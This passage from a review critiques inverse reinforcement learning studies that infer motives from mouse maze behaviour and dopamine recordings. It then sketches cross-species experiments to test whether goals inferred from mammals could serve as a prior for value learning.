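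These studies show that IRL can recover, from movement alone, a strong motive that the experimenters created. They are less convincing as evidence that it can discover unknown motives. Sheng and colleagues chose three goals partly because they knew that the maze had a water port and a home, although they also report that predictions levelled off from four goals. They penalised frequent changes of goal only in the mouse experiment, which partly explains the tidy periods in which a mouse pursues one goal. They say their results suggest that animals switch between separate goals. But the rival models they list for the mouse test do not include Ashwood and colleagues' model, in which goals fade in and out, so the test does not show whether goals switch or fade.

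The comparison between the two groups also doesn't show that thirst produces the "water" goal, because the mice without that goal were not thirsty and had no water port. To test the effect of thirst alone, an experimenter would have to give both groups a port.

The names of the goals are a further assumption, because the program recovers where the mouse goes and researchers supply the reason. Ashwood and colleagues call the goal that takes a mouse back to the entrance "home", while *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* calls much the same movement "tired". A mouse might go to the entrance to rest, to hide or to be with other mice, and in Panksepp's terms these would be different motives. An experimenter could tell some of these motives apart by changing one need at a time. For example, a sleep-deprived mouse should go home more if the goal is rest, and a mouse that smells a cat should go home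 more if the goal is safety.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares reward maps that several methods infer from mice in a maze. It measures their correlation with maps from an earlier study, a hand-made map with rewards in the expected places, and a random map. The maps from its own method agreed strongly with the first two, and those from Ashwood and colleagues' method agreed even more closely with the earlier study's maps. The random map is a useful control that few value-learning papers include. But agreement between programs that analyse the same mice under similar assumptions is weak evidence that the assumptions are right.

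A measurement from the brain is a more independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recordings of mice that wandered freely in an arena with no reward from the experimenters. The program divided their behaviour into short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred how rewarding each moment was. The inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with the mice's measured dopamine levels, which means they accounted for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This is low, but even a perfect method would not reach 100%, because dopamine also depends on how much reward the animal expected. This is one of the few results in which evidence other than behaviour supports rewards inferred from behaviour.

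### Comparing species

Sarma and Hay suggest using documentaries, films and short clips from YouTube for their proposed comparison of goals inferred from videos, and they mention animals other than mammals as a further group to compare. Non-mammals would be a valuable control because if lizards turned out to have the same goals as dogs and people, the core would not be specifically mammalian, although it might still make a good prior.

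The mouse studies show how far this is from being practical. In the maze, researchers knew every position a mouse could occupy, every move it could make and where each move led, but they would have none of this information for a clip of a dog on a beach. The clips are also a biased sample, because people film pets when they are being funny or affectionate, which would make play and attachment look more important than they are. Film characters behave the way a scriptwriter thinks people do. A learner set to find three goals in each species would find three in each, and the researchers might then give them matching names.

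Researchers could run a smaller version with present methods, using similar mazes for mice and rats and a virtual one for people. They would vary hunger, danger and the presence of a companion in the same way for each species. They would choose the number of goals by how well each model predicts new recordings, and ask people who had not been told the species to name the goals. The experiment would probably find that all three species seek food when hungry, which few people doubt. Conditions with a distressed companion would be more informative, because the evidence for care and attachment is thinner and homeostatic theory does not yet have a formula for them.

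To test whether the result is useful as a prior, the researchers could give one learner the weights estimated from the rats and mice, a second learner flat weights, and a third the animal weights in shuffled order. Each would then watch the same people in the virtual maze. If the first learner predicted people's choices from fewer examples than the other two, that would support Sarma and Hay's main claim. If it did no better than the learner with shuffled weights, any advantage over the flat prior would have come from the general shape of the weights, such as a few large ones among many small ones, and not from what mammals have in common.
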